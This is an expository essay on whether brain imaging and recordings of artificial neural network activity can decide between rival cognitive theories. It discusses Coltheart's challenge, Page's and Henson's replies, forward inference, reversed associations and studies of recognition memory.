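# Can recordings of internal activity decide between theories of cognitive processes?

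## What would it take for a recording to decide between two theories?

Cognitive psychology studies how people perceive, remember, reason and choose. Its theories describe steps that nobody can watch directly, such as a search through memory, and for a long time researchers tested them almost entirely against what people answered, how often they erred and how long they took. Since the early 1990s, researchers have also been able to track changes in blood oxygen inside the brains of healthy volunteers as they work on a task. Artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples, can be examined much more closely, because researchers can read every number the program computes on the way to its answer. In both fields, people have hoped that recordings of internal activity would decide between two rival accounts of how a task is done.

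A simple memory task shows why researchers might need recordings of internal activity to decide between two theories. A volunteer memorises four digits, then sees a single digit and presses a key to report whether it was one of the four. One theory holds that people check the memorised digits one after another, which psychologists call a serial search. The other holds that they check all the digits at once, in parallel. Lengthening the list seems an easy way to test this. If people check one digit at a time, each added digit should add the same delay. If they check all the digits at once, and the checks don't slow each other down, six digits should take little longer than two.

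Even if response times rise in a straight line as the list gets longer, the parallel theory can still explain them if the simultaneous checks share a limited supply of effort. Suppose a serial searcher needs 40 milliseconds per check on average, and a check in progress is equally likely to end at any moment. Four checks then take 160 milliseconds on average. A parallel searcher starts all four together, each at a quarter of full speed. At that speed a single check would take 160 milliseconds on average, but with four running, the first finishes after an average of 40 milliseconds. The remaining three then share the effort, each running at a third of full speed, and the next one finishes an average of 40 milliseconds later. In symbols, if one check at full speed finishes at rate *v*, then *k* checks at rate *v*/*k* each produce their next completion at rate *k* × *v*/*k* = *v*, which is the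 serial rate. The two theories therefore predict the same distribution of response times, not just the same average, at every list length, so collecting more response times from this task would never separate them.

Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart" by experiment. One reason is that experimenters have often confused the serial-or-parallel question with other assumptions in each theory: whether the search stops at a match or runs through the whole list, whether the speed of one check depends on another, and whether the available capacity grows with the number of items. A theorist who is free to adjust these assumptions can often make either model fit the results. However, Townsend and colleagues also list experimental designs that have separated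 the models, and *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, an article in *Psychological Science*, attributes many of the failures to weak designs and describes better ones.

Behaviour can also fail to decide between theories because it comes at the end of the process. Henson (2006), in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, makes this point about recognition memory, the ability to tell that one has met something before. A person may use several kinds of information to make this judgement, but has to combine them into a single answer. Some theorists think the answer depends on one quantity, the strength of the memory, while others think it depends on two processes, recollecting the occasion and finding the item familiar. Experiments in which people separated what they "remembered" from what they "knew" looked like evidence for two processes, until other theorists pointed out that a single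 scale of strength with two cut-off points would explain the same results.

In the digit task, the two theories differ on how many checks are under way at a given instant. Under the serial theory there is never more than one, while under the parallel theory there are four at the start. An instrument that could detect individual checks would quickly decide between the theories. Most of the difficulty is that real instruments fall short of this, and that a researcher has to make other assumptions before counting a reading as a check.

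### Cognitive theories and three questions about them

Both accounts of the digit task are cognitive theories, because they describe the processes and representations behind a performance without referring to the hardware that carries them out. Roskies (2009), in *Brain-Mind and Structure-Function Relationships*, describes the strict form of this idea found in the work of the psychologist Max Coltheart. In this form, a theory may mention inputs, outputs and the functions that connect them, but not where in the brain a function takes place or what mechanism performs it. For example, "check the items one at a time until none is left" would be the same theory whether a brain, a chip or a clerk with a card index did the checking.

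It helps to separate three questions, the first of which is where a process happens. Researchers might find a patch of cortex that becomes more active as the list of digits gets longer. This would be a real discovery about the brain, but it wouldn't decide between a serial and a parallel search, because either could take place there. Much brain imaging has been mapping of this sort. In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI*, Logothetis put the share of imaging papers on locating functions at about 43%.

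Another question is which process is at work. A volunteer in the digit task might search her memory, repeat the digits under her breath, or guess when the list gets too long, and a recording might help to show which. The remaining question, which theory of the task is right, is the hardest to answer, because we can know that people search their memory without knowing how the search runs. An answer to one question can support an answer to another. If a patch of cortex is active only when people repeat words silently, then activity there is evidence about which process they are using. If one theory of the task requires silent repetition and its rival rules it out, that activity is also evidence about which theory is right, though each step of this inference needs its own support.

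### What fMRI measures

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks oxygen in the blood as a sign of neural activity. Active neurons use oxygen, which raises the amount of deoxygenated haemoglobin in the local blood. Blood flow then increases, and in the classic experiments on the brain's sensory areas, its percentage increase was about two to four times that of oxygen use. The extra blood flushes deoxygenated haemoglobin away. This drop strengthens the scanner's signal, which researchers interpret as a rise in neural activity.

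The last step of that reading is open to dispute. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, scanned 40 volunteers and estimated oxygen use alongside the ordinary blood-oxygenation-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. In about 40% of the places where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use seemed to move the opposite way. Other researchers reanalysed the data and found that the estimates of oxygen use varied too much between people to give a reliable direction in 77.2% of the places where the signal changed significantly. Where the signal had risen, oxygen use reliably agreed with it in 26% of places and reliably opposed it in only 0.4%. Where the signal had fallen, oxygen use reliably agreed with it in 1.7% and reliably opposed it in 14.6%. So a rise in the signal still looks like a reasonable sign of activity, at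 least where the direction of oxygen use can be determined, but a fall looks like a poor sign of reduced activity.

The signal is also coarse. The scanner yields one number for each voxel, a small block of tissue, and in the 300 most cited cognitive studies that Logothetis examined in 2008, the average voxel measured 55 cubic millimetres. He says such a voxel contains 5.5 million neurons, although the density he gives elsewhere in the same article (20,000 to 30,000 neurons per cubic millimetre) implies between one and two million. Researchers cannot easily tell from this number whether the neurons are exciting or inhibiting their neighbours, or whether a change reflects the task itself or a general shift in alertness. An image of the whole brain takes up to a few seconds, far longer than a search of 160 milliseconds. If a check uses the same energy in both theories of the digit task, the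 total signal would also be the same.

Since the whole brain is always active, one image means little without another to compare it with. A contrast is the signal in one condition minus the signal in another, computed voxel by voxel. To isolate memory search, researchers might subtract trials with one digit from trials with six. The difference reflects search alone only if the longer list adds more searching and changes nothing else. Psychologists call this the assumption of pure insertion. Six digits probably also take more rehearsal and more attention. Logothetis considers the assumption often untenable, and he expects it to fail for neurons even where it holds for cognitive processes, because responses in the brain are not simply additive.

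A difference between two recordings can have a cause other than the one a theory proposes, as happened in research on V5, a motion-sensitive area of the brain. After people watch a pattern drift in one direction for a while, a still pattern seems to drift the other way. Researchers found a stronger V5 signal during this illusion than when the earlier pattern had moved in both directions, and they took the difference as direct evidence of neurons tuned to one direction of motion. But a still pattern that appears to move also attracts attention, which raises the signal. When a later experiment gave people a second visual task to keep their attention constant, the difference disappeared. The conclusion may still have been true, since most V5 neurons in monkeys are tuned this way, but the difference in signal was not good evidence for it.

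### Reading and changing a neural network

Recordings of an artificial neural network don't have these blood-related problems. A network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the previous ones, using weights set during training. The numbers the layers compute for a particular input are the network's activations. A researcher can save all of them exactly, run the same input again and get the same values.

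The activations come without labels, however. To find out what information they carry, researchers often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations alone. They might record the activations for several thousand sentences, half with a singular subject and half with a plural one, train the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does well on the unseen sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that a simple classifier can pick up, but the network may not use it.

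To test whether a network uses an activation, researchers change it and watch the output. They can delete the activation by setting it to zero or to its average value. If the network then starts to get its verbs wrong, it may have been relying on that activation, but the errors may also arise because the deletion put the network into a state that no real input would produce. A less disruptive method, called an interchange intervention, replaces the activation's value with the one it takes on a different input, and human neuroscience has no method as precise.

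Even so, if we train a network on the digit task, we can ask almost the same three questions: which layer holds the memorised digits, whether the network compares them with the new digit or relies on some shortcut, and whether it makes the comparisons one at a time or all at once. Complete access to the numbers inside the network solves the measurement problem, but we still have to say what, in terms of those numbers, would count as a comparison.

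### Favouring one theory over another

Here, a recording decides between two theories if it gives good reason to favour one over the other, even if it proves neither. On Roskies's reading, Coltheart applied a similar standard when he claimed in 2006 that no brain imaging had yet distinguished between competing psychological theories. He wanted only data that make one theory "a sounder bet" than the other.

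The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a finding favors one theory over its rival. It is the probability of the finding if the first theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. For example, if a recorded pattern has a probability of 0.6 when people search in parallel and 0.2 when they search serially, the ratio is 3. Someone who started out thinking the two theories equally likely should now put the odds at 3 to 1 for parallel search, or 75%. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 9 for parallel search should move to 3 to 9, or 25%, and can reasonably still doubt it. If the pattern had a probability of 0.6 under both theories, the ratio would be 1, and the finding shouldn't change anyone's odds, however striking the image looked.

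The ratio compares only the theories a researcher includes, and a third theory might give the same pattern a probability of 0.9. A cognitive theory also cannot supply these probabilities on its own, because it does not describe tissue or activations. A researcher has to add a bridging assumption that links the processes in the theory to physical structures, and the ratio is only as trustworthy as that assumption.

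Two kinds of inference from recordings to cognition recur in this debate. In what Henson calls forward inference, researchers take qualitatively different activity in two conditions as evidence for the theory that says the conditions differ in a process. In reverse inference, they take activity in a particular brain region, or in a particular feature of a network, as evidence that a particular process is present.

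In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, Poldrack used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons to test a common reverse inference, that activity in Broca's area, a region towards the front of the left hemisphere, means a person is processing language. The region was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (about 19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (about 8.5%). Activity was therefore about 2.3 times as likely in comparisons that involved language, which is enough to raise an even chance of language processing to 69%. By a common convention, ratios between 1 and 3 count as weak evidence and only those above 10 as strong. The ratio also depended on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide, because a larger block of tissue responds to more kinds of task.

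Poldrack's ratio concerns whether a process is present, so it can help decide between theories only when they disagree about whether that process occurs. If two theories of reading both include language processing, activity in Broca's area would not favor either one, even if the area were active in every reader and in nobody else.

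## What did Coltheart say that neuroimaging had failed to do?

Max Coltheart, a cognitive psychologist at Macquarie University in Australia, claimed that facts about the brain could never help anyone choose between cognitive theories, and also that no imaging study had yet done so. These claims are easy to confuse. A single study that did help would refute both, but even a long run of unhelpful studies wouldn't establish the first, because the next one might be better designed.

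### In principle or only so far?

Cognitive neuropsychologists study people with brain damage or developmental disorders to find out how normal cognition works. In *Brain imaging, connectionism, and cognitive neuropsychology*, Coltheart (2004) asked whether their field needed any "neuro" at all. He described an "ultra-cognitive-neuropsychological" position on which it does not. People who take this position hold that brain activity could not, in principle, confirm or refute a theory of how the mind processes information. Coltheart compared the brain to a computer. On this view, someone could know all about a machine's hardware and still know nothing serious about its software.

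The comparison is appealing because one program can run on many kinds of machine, so nobody can work out what the hardware is like from the program alone. But observing the hardware can still help to tell which of two programs is running. Suppose one program saves its results to disk after every step, while its rival saves them only at the end. An engineer who knew how the machine carries out a save could tell them apart by watching the disk. That knowledge is a bridging assumption, and a brain researcher would need one too.

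Another argument for the same position is that it is very hard to work out what a system is doing from physical information alone. McGeer (2007), in *Why neuroscience matters to cognitive neuropsychology*, agrees that this is hard, but points out that researchers can use behaviour and the brain together, and let each limit what they say about the other.

It isn't clear how far Coltheart held this position himself. He attributed it to an "ultra-cognitive-neuropsychologist" and called it extreme, but Roskies and McGeer both treat it as his own view. McGeer adds that in the 2004 article Coltheart also considered a milder possibility, that no neuroscientific evidence so far bears on the assumptions behind cognitive theories, and rejected it in favour of the stronger position. He sounded more cautious two years later in *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on*, where he and Caramazza say only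 that one of them "has expressed doubts" about whether facts about the mind limit what the brain could be like. They describe the question of limits in either direction as controversial.

Coltheart (2006), in *What has functional neuroimaging told us about the mind (so far)?*, defended only the claim about practice, and allowed that future studies might prove him wrong. He also accepted, at least for the sake of argument, Henson's assumption that psychological functions map systematically onto brain structures. That assumption seems incompatible with the view that brain facts are irrelevant in principle.

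Coltheart still held on to the question of principle. In *What can neuroimaging tell us about the mind?*, slides for a talk in Canberra, Roe (2008) quotes him as saying that the question would deserve much more attention if nobody could find a successful example. Coltheart (2013) put the matter differently in *How Can Functional Neuroimaging Inform Cognitive Theories?*, where he wrote that researchers who want to test a cognitive theory with imaging must first add explicit proposals about how cognition relates to the brain. This condition allows for the possibility that brain data could matter to cognitive theories.

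### The 2006 criterion

Coltheart stated exactly what would count as a counterexample. A researcher has to begin with two theories, Ta and Tb, both expressed solely at the psychological level. Ta must predict some pattern of imaging data, X, and Tb must predict that X will not occur. An imaging study then has to show whether X occurs. According to Roe, the theories also had to be ones that cognitive psychologists had seriously entertained, so a researcher couldn't invent a weak rival to meet the test. Findings about where in the brain a process takes place were irrelevant.

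The criterion is stricter than Coltheart's aim for it, which was to find data that give good reason to favour one theory. Suppose "predicts" means that X has a probability of 0.95 under Ta and 0.05 under Tb. The likelihood ratio is then 19 in favour of Ta if X occurs, and 19 in favour of Tb if it does not. Either result would be strong evidence by the convention that Poldrack used. But a pattern with a probability of 0.6 under Ta and 0.3 under Tb would also favour Ta, with a ratio of 2, although neither theory clearly predicts the pattern or rules it out. Much of the later disagreement depends on which of these standards one applies.

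The wording of Coltheart's challenge is also a problem, because a purely psychological theory predicts nothing about blood oxygen on its own. Roskies concludes that nobody could have met the challenge as Coltheart framed it, and so does *A trick question* (2012), a blog post on Coltheart's article. Roskies proposes letting researchers add bridging assumptions to each theory before deriving its predictions. This seems a fair reading of Coltheart, since he had already granted that some systematic mapping exists.

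### How he answered the proposed examples

The journal *Cortex* published the 2006 article as the opening piece of a forum. Other researchers replied to Coltheart's challenge with examples or arguments, and he then answered the examples one at a time. Most of the respondents disagreed with him, but he rejected their examples. He rejected those from Carlo Umiltà on attention and John Jonides on working memory partly because he thought the theories involved were really about the brain.

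Coltheart had used the same method in the article itself. *Can Cognitive Neuroscience Tell Us Anything About the Mind?* (Dean, 2007) describes one of the studies Coltheart criticised there, by Ramnani and Miall, on how people work out what somebody else is about to do. One theory is that people roughly simulate the other person's state of mind, and the other is that they apply something like a theory about how that person behaves. Ramnani and Miall expected activity in one part of the brain if people simulate and in a different part if they theorise. The results were less clear-cut, and Coltheart argued that they gave neither theory substantial support and refuted neither.

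His method is most convincing in a proposal about reading numerals aloud. There are three theories of how people get from the printed "7" to the spoken word "seven": they always use the number's meaning, they never use it, or they use it only in some circumstances. The intraparietal sulcus, a fold in the parietal lobe, becomes active when people think about quantities. So it seems that this region should be active every time people read a numeral aloud if the first theory is right, never if the second is, and only some of the time if the third is.

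Coltheart replied that the region is also active in tasks that don't require the meaning. Seeing a "7" may bring its meaning to mind automatically, even if the reader doesn't use that meaning to produce the spoken word. Constant activity is then about as likely under all three theories, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Seron and Fias, who made the proposal, had also noticed this problem.

His reply to an example about attention is less convincing. The researchers had treated activity in the right posterior parietal region as a sign that people were shifting their attention without moving their eyes. Coltheart objected that this works only if controlling such shifts is the region's sole function, which it is not. The objection is right if the aim is to prove that a shift took place. But activity in a region with several functions can still provide some evidence, as it does in Broca's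 area for language. Coltheart needed to show that the evidence in this case was too weak to matter.

Even when two theories appear to make opposite predictions, the data may not decide between them. Henson had discussed two accounts of how people form memories. On what he called the structural account, a specialised system forms memories whatever the person is doing. On the proceduralist account, memories are by-products of whatever processing a task involves. Henson reasoned that the brain regions whose activity is associated with later remembering should stay the same across tasks if the structural account is right, and should change if the proceduralist account is right.

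One experiment compared thinking about a word's meaning with attending to its spelling, and found a shared region in the left medial temporal lobe. Another compared meaning with sound and found different regions for the two tasks. The first result seemed to support the structural account, and the second the proceduralist one. Mike Page, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire who also wrote for the *Cortex* issue, pointed out that both accounts could be true at once, because remembering might depend on a general system as well as on the processing specific to each task.

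### Why Page thought the failures were no accident

Page agreed with Coltheart and tried to explain why imaging had contributed so little. His paper *What can't functional neuroimaging tell the cognitive psychologist?* begins with a common defence of imaging, that it gives researchers one more thing to measure alongside speed and accuracy. Page replies that they could also measure a volunteer's body temperature, but usually don't because no theory of memory or reading makes definite predictions about it. In his view, most cognitive theories make no definite predictions about blood oxygen either, so researchers aren't justified in using it to choose between them.

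He also argues that finding out where a process happens doesn't reveal how it works. Suppose a colleague sends you a spreadsheet that lists every stage in producing a spoken word and the brain area responsible for it. The next day she sends a corrected version because the two columns were out of line. Every stage now has a different location, but your understanding of how people produce words hasn't changed.

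Differences in location can even mislead. Low and high notes activate different patches of the auditory cortex, in an orderly map. The more natural conclusion is that the brain does the same job for both in slightly different places. Someone who took different locations as a sign of different processes would instead conclude that people detect low notes by one method and high notes by another.

Page accepts that imaging can roughly locate processes. He cites Indefrey and Levelt's large review of the brain areas involved in word production. Indefrey and Levelt interpreted all the results through a single theory, and said that the experiments could not distinguish this theory from its competitors. The competing theories mostly agree about the stages of word production and disagree about how information flows between them.

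However, Page's requirement that a theory make a *necessary* prediction is too strong. In the digit task, even the parallel theory's prediction about response times depends on a further assumption about whether the checks share a limited supply of effort. If we excluded every measurement that needs such an assumption, we would also lose a good deal of behavioural evidence. Page can reply that cognitive theories exist to explain behaviour, so they must predict something about it, but they don't have to predict anything about blood oxygen. This difference gives researchers a reason to examine the bridging assumptions in imaging more closely, but not a reason to reject imaging whatever those assumptions are.

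He also expects that any theory detailed enough to predict the scanner's signal would already differ from its rivals in the behaviour it predicts, so scans wouldn't help decide between them. That may often be true, but the serial and parallel theories of the digit task can predict the same response times even though they differ on how many checks are under way at once.

Page is most persuasive on reading aloud, which was Coltheart's own field. Coltheart was a leading advocate of the dual-route theory, according to which readers have two ways of turning print into sound. One is to look up the whole word, which they need to do for irregular words like "pint". The other is to apply general rules that link letters to sounds, which they need to do for invented words like "slint". Scanning readers to see whether "pint" and "slint" activate different brain regions might seem to test this theory.

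But on the dual-route theory, both routes start work on every string of letters. Advocates need this to explain why irregular words take longer to read, since the rules produce a wrong pronunciation that the reader has to overcome. The two routes could also lie intermingled in the same tissue. If the same regions were active for both kinds of word, the theory would survive. If different regions were active, the main rival, the so-called single-route model, could probably explain that too, because it also contains a direct path from spelling to sound and a longer one through meaning. Coltheart had much to gain from imaging results that seemed to favour two routes, but Page observes that he refused to count them because no imaging result could have gone against him.

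### Two debates that Coltheart thought behaviour had decided

To show what success looked like, Coltheart gave two examples in which he thought that evidence from healthy readers and from patients had done what imaging had not. Henson (2006) disputed both of them in his reply, *What has (neuro)psychology told us about the mind (so far)?*

One debate was about whether readers convert all the letters of a word into sounds at the same time or do part of the conversion from left to right. Coltheart favoured the left-to-right theory and cited three findings. One was that irregular words are slow to read, but the delay is smaller when the irregular part comes later in the word. "Chef" is irregular in its first sound, for instance, and "pint" in its second. This makes sense if readers apply spelling-to-sound rules from left to right while also looking up the whole word. They reach an early irregularity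 before the lookup is finished, but the lookup may already be complete by the time they reach a late one.

The other findings concern sounds that two words share. People name the ink colour of an invented word faster if the word contains the first sound of the colour's name, and how much faster depends on where in the word that sound comes. A word hidden by a mask can also speed up the reading of the next word if the two share a sound, and this effect also depends on the sound's position.

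Henson offered other explanations for all three results. Zorzi had built a computer model that converts letters to sounds entirely in parallel, and it reproduced the results for irregular words. The model's performance depended on how consistently a spelling goes with a pronunciation, which tends to vary with position in real words. Kinoshita and Woollams had argued that the masked-word effect arises later, when the reader prepares to speak. People have to say a word's sounds in order however they worked them out, so both theories would predict the effect. If this is right, something similar should happen when people name pictures, which involves no reading. Henson suspected that the same explanation would also account for the ink-colour result.

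These explanations weaken Coltheart's case but do not overturn it. Other researchers had already challenged Zorzi's account, and the extension to ink colours was only a suspicion. Coltheart had also sent Henson further evidence, such as the finding that extra letters affect the reading times of real and invented words differently. Henson knew of no data that contradicted the left-to-right theory, and did not claim that the evidence favoured the parallel one. He objected that the findings did not favour Coltheart's theory as strongly as Coltheart had said. Coltheart may well have been right about which theory was more likely to be correct.

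The other debate was about whether people need to know what an irregular word means to read it aloud. If they do, everyone who has lost knowledge of word meanings should have trouble with such words, but if they don't, at least some of these patients should read them normally. Coltheart cited four single-case studies of patients who read them normally, and took this as strong evidence that people can read irregular words aloud without knowing what they mean.

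Caramazza and Coltheart explain why cognitive neuropsychologists rely on so few patients. If a theory includes *n* components and *m* connections between them, and brain damage can knock out each one independently, there are 2 to the power of (*n* + *m*) possible patterns of damage. With six components and six connections, that makes 4,096. Two patients will therefore rarely have the same pattern, and averaging over a group may hide important differences between patients. But a single patient is enough to refute a theory that rules out her pattern of abilities.

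Henson countered with data that Woollams and colleagues had presented at a conference in April 2005. They had studied 48 people with semantic dementia, a disease in which patients gradually lose their knowledge of meanings. Patients with poorer knowledge of meaning had more trouble reading irregular words, and the correlation was highly reliable. Three patients at first read irregular words normally despite a detectable loss of meaning, much like the patients Coltheart had cited, but their reading of these words became abnormal as the loss got worse. Henson concluded that the patient data favoured the rival of the theory Coltheart had chosen.

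The correlation is not enough to support that conclusion. Reading and knowledge of meaning would decline together if one depended on the other, but also if the disease spread at a similar pace through the tissue that supports each. The second explanation would also account for the three patients who got worse. But Henson's evidence does weaken Coltheart's argument from single cases. A patient who has lost some knowledge of meaning may have enough left to read "pint" correctly, so her normal reading refutes the rival theory only if that theory implies that any loss should cause errors. To decide between the theories, researchers would need to know how much knowledge of meaning correct reading requires, which neither theory specifies in its general form.

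### Does any psychological evidence meet the standard?

Henson concluded from these disputes that a single set of data rarely, if ever, gives unequivocal support to a theory, and that psychologists gradually come to favour whichever theory gathers the most support, in something like natural selection. Alternative explanations for an imaging result are therefore normal, and researchers should respond to one by designing an experiment that tests it against the original.

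McGeer similarly argues that anyone who wants to keep a theory of normal reading despite evidence from patients can change the account of what the brain damage did. To draw conclusions about healthy people from patients, cognitive neuropsychologists have to assume that everyone's mind has the same basic organisation, that damage can remove one part while leaving others working, and that the remaining parts don't reorganise. Conclusions from imaging likewise depend on assuming a systematic mapping.

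Coltheart had not asked for unequivocal evidence, so Henson was partly attacking a standard that Coltheart had rejected. But Coltheart did not always apply his own moderate standard to imaging. When he objected that a brain region has more than one function, he was pointing to an alternative explanation, and his examples from reading have alternative explanations too. They would fail if an alternative explanation were enough to disqualify a finding. If a finding only has to make one theory more likely than its rival, some of the evidence on reading probably passes, but critics of an imaging study then have to show that its result is about equally likely under both theories. Coltheart showed this for the study of numerals, but for the study of attention he listed the region's other functions, which is not enough to show it.

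Treating the two kinds of evidence alike still doesn't supply the successful imaging study that Coltheart was asking for. Henson admitted that some of the faults Coltheart had found in his examples were real. He also doubted that imaging alone could ever establish the mapping between processes and brain structures, and proposed to adopt the mapping as a working assumption and judge it by the success of the field. Caramazza had defended the assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology in much the same way. But this defence only works for a field that has had some successes, and whether imaging had any was in dispute. Henson still wanted to defend one example, his study of people who "remembered" a word or merely "knew" that they had seen it.

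## How does forward inference work, and what did it show about recognition memory?

Henson's defence of his memory study relies on forward inference. Henson (2005) called it "function-to-structure deduction" in *What can functional neuroimaging tell the experimental psychologist?* and gave it the shorter name a year later. Activity supports the theory that two conditions involve different processes only if it differs in kind between them, not just in amount, because under the rival theory people may use the same processes to a different extent in each condition.

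A researcher can make a forward inference without knowing what any brain region does. The location and number of the regions don't matter. By contrast, to infer language processing from activity in Broca's area, a researcher has to know how often other tasks activate it.

Forward inference assumes that, within one experiment, people don't use different regions for the same process in different conditions. Henson calls this assumption weak systematicity. If people searched their memory with one region for short words and another for long words, the activity would differ in kind even though the process was the same. Strong systematicity is a one-to-one mapping between processes and regions or networks. An unambiguous reverse inference needs this strong form, because activity proves that a process is present only if nothing else could have caused it. Forward inference can work even if one region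 serves many processes.

Finding a difference in kind is stronger evidence than failing to find one. Suppose the probability of finding such a difference is 0.05 if the processes are the same, because weak systematicity might fail or the statistics might be misleading. Suppose it is 0.5 if the processes differ, because they might use the same tissue or differ only in rapid communication between regions, which fMRI could miss. Finding a difference then favours different processes by 10 to 1, while failing to find one favours the same-process theory by only 0.95 to 0.5, or about 2 to 1.

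### Differences in kind and differences in amount

Many imaging results look like differences in kind when they are not. The usual software tests each voxel separately and colours in the ones that pass a statistical threshold. Suppose a condition raises the signal by 1.0 in region 1 and by 0.9 in region 2, but the measurements in region 2 are noisier, so only region 1 passes. Another condition has almost the same effects, but with noisier measurements in region 1, so only region 2 passes. The maps seem to show people using different parts of the brain in the two conditions, although a region that misses the threshold may still have been active.

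Henson therefore asks for an interaction between region and condition, which means that the change in signal from one condition to the other differs between the two regions. If the signal goes from 2 to 3 in region 1 and from 2 to 1 in region 2, the changes are +1 and −1, and the interaction is their difference, 2.

Even a reliable interaction can come from a single process. The brain's ventricles contain fluid and no neurons, so a voxel there doesn't change in any condition and will interact with any voxel that responds to the task. Two regions may also be connected so that a process that excites one suppresses the other. To exclude both possibilities, Henson adds a baseline condition and requires activity in both regions to change from baseline in the same direction in at least one condition of interest.

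The remaining problem is that blood flow may respond differently to neural activity in different parts of the brain. Suppose one process produces neural activity of 0, 1 and 2 in both regions across three conditions. Region 1 gives a signal of 0, 1 and 2, while region 2 is close to the limit of its blood supply and gives 0, 1 and 1.2. Both signals rise from the baseline, and there is an interaction, because the last step is 1 in region 1 and only 0.2 in region 2, even though the neural activity was the same. A limit on blood flow can shrink a difference between two conditions but can't reverse it. A crossover, in which region 1 is more active in one condition and region 2 is more active in the other, therefore rules out this explanation.

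The whole pattern is called a reversed association. The table compares it with a mirror image, which also has a crossover but fails the baseline test. C0 is the baseline, and C1 and C2 are the conditions of interest.

| | C0 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1, in both patterns | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Region 2, mirror image | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Region 2, reversed association | 1 | 3 | 2 |

### Why a single quantity cannot produce a reversed association

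Suppose that only one process is at work, that its extent differs between conditions, and that each region's signal depends only on that extent. The relationship only has to be monotonic, which means that as the extent increases, a region's signal can't rise in one part of the range and fall in another. It doesn't have to be proportional, and it can differ between the two regions.

One process can easily produce the mirror image. Let its extent *p* be 1, 2 and 3 in the three conditions. If region 1 gives a signal of *p* and region 2 gives a signal of 4 − *p*, the first signal rises from 1 to 3 while the second falls from 3 to 1.

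A single process cannot explain the reversed association. Region 1's signals in C0, C1 and C2 are 1, 2 and 3. A monotonic relationship keeps the middle value in the middle, so the extent of the process in C1 must lie between its extents in C0 and C2. Region 2's signal in C1 would then also have to lie between its signals in the other two conditions, which are 1 and 2, but it is 3. Two processes can explain the signals if region 1 follows one with extents of 1, 2 and 3, and region 2 follows another with extents of 1, 3 and 2.

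This proof needs two measurements of every condition. In many behavioural experiments, researchers analyse only one, such as response time. *How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) shows that a single measurement can establish little about the number of processes. It discusses an experiment in which Pinel and colleagues asked people whether a number was larger or smaller than a target. They presented the number as a numeral or a word, and varied how far it was from the target. Each factor added its own delay, regardless of the other. People might have read the number and then compared it in a separate step, but a single process could produce the same times if format and distance both contribute to one overall load (*u* × distance + *v* × format) and response time rises with that load. Even a crossover in response times could come from one process, if its output rises and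 then falls as the load grows.

The brain scans from the same experiment provided the second measurement. Broadly, one region responded to the number's format but not to its distance from the target, and another responded to distance but not to format. If both regions followed a single quantity, the first could distinguish the formats only if every word had more of that quantity than every numeral, or every word had less. The second region then could not respond the same way to near numbers in both formats but differently to far ones. This argument against a single quantity depends on the undetected effects being absent, or at least too small to change the order of the conditions.

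The proof does not always hold when a region's response is not monotonic, as in Page's example of the auditory cortex. If region 1 responds most to the highest of three notes and region 2 to the middle one, their activity for the low, middle and high notes could be 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, respectively. Henson accepts the example but replies that the answer depends on the level of description. The two regions detect different pitches, so they do different things, but the auditory cortex as a whole has one function, representing pitch. This reply is reasonable, but it means that researchers have to know which level the rival theories describe before they count processes.

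A reversed association also doesn't reveal where the different processes are. Two regions might perform the same operation on inputs that earlier regions have transformed in different ways. If signals only travel forwards, the different processes must lie in the two regions or before them, but if signals travel in both directions, they could be anywhere in the connected network. Wherever they are, the reversed association is still evidence against a theory in which only one process responds to the experimental manipulation.

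By 2011, few imaging studies had produced a clear reversed association, at least in regions that the researchers had chosen independently of the test. A researcher might search many thousands of voxels for one that is more active in C1 and another that is more active in C2, then test the same data for a crossover. Many such pairs will occur by chance, so the researcher has to correct the statistics for the search. Henson acknowledged in 2006 that this was an issue for his own examples.

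### What the 1999 study found

Forward inference is well suited to the debate between single-process and dual-process theories of recognition memory, because the theories disagree about whether two kinds of judgement involve the same processes. In *Recollection and Familiarity in Recognition Memory*, Henson, Rugg and colleagues (1999) scanned 12 volunteers as they studied words and later tried to recognise them. For each test word, volunteers reported whether they remembered a detail of seeing it earlier ("Remember"), found it familiar without any such detail ("Know"), or thought it was new.

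On the single-process theory, Remember and Know judgements differ only in memory strength. On the dual-process theory, Remember judgements draw more on recollection and Know judgements more on familiarity. Coltheart took the single-process theory to predict identical brain activity for both judgements. Henson corrected him, because regions that track memory strength should still be more active for stronger memories.

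A region in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the back of the brain's midline, was more active for Remember than for Know judgements, while a region on the right side of the frontal lobe showed the reverse. Both regions were also more active than when volunteers correctly called a word new, and Henson later reported that the interaction between region and judgement was significant. By his criteria, this was a difference in kind, and it favoured the dual-process theory.

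The evidence against the single-process theory came mainly from the frontal region. In that theory, memory strength is lowest for new words, higher for Know judgements and highest for Remember judgements. The posterior cingulate was most active for Remember judgements, as a region that follows memory strength would be. The frontal region was most active for Know judgements, which no monotonic response to memory strength can explain. If something other than memory caused the frontal activity, most of the evidence against the single-process theory would disappear.

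### The confidence study and a third theory

Henson and his colleagues suspected that the frontal activity had another cause. When a word seems familiar but no details come to mind, people may check more carefully before they answer, which Henson calls "monitoring". Monitoring would make the frontal region more active for Know judgements even if memory consisted of a single quantity.

They tested this idea in a study published in 2000. Volunteers again tried to recognise words in the scanner, but this time they reported whether each word was old or new and whether their confidence was high or low. If the frontal region followed memory strength, its activity should have changed steadily from "new, high confidence" through the two low-confidence answers to "old, high confidence". If it was involved in monitoring, it should have been most active for the two low-confidence answers, since these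 are closest to the boundary between old and new.

The frontal region was most active when confidence was low, whether people answered "old" or "new". The posterior cingulate was still most active for confident "old" answers. Activity again differed in kind between the conditions, but a new theory could explain both studies. On this theory, memory has a single strength, and people do extra checking when that strength is close to the boundary between "old" and "new". Remember judgements usually come with high confidence, so they need less checking than Know judgements.

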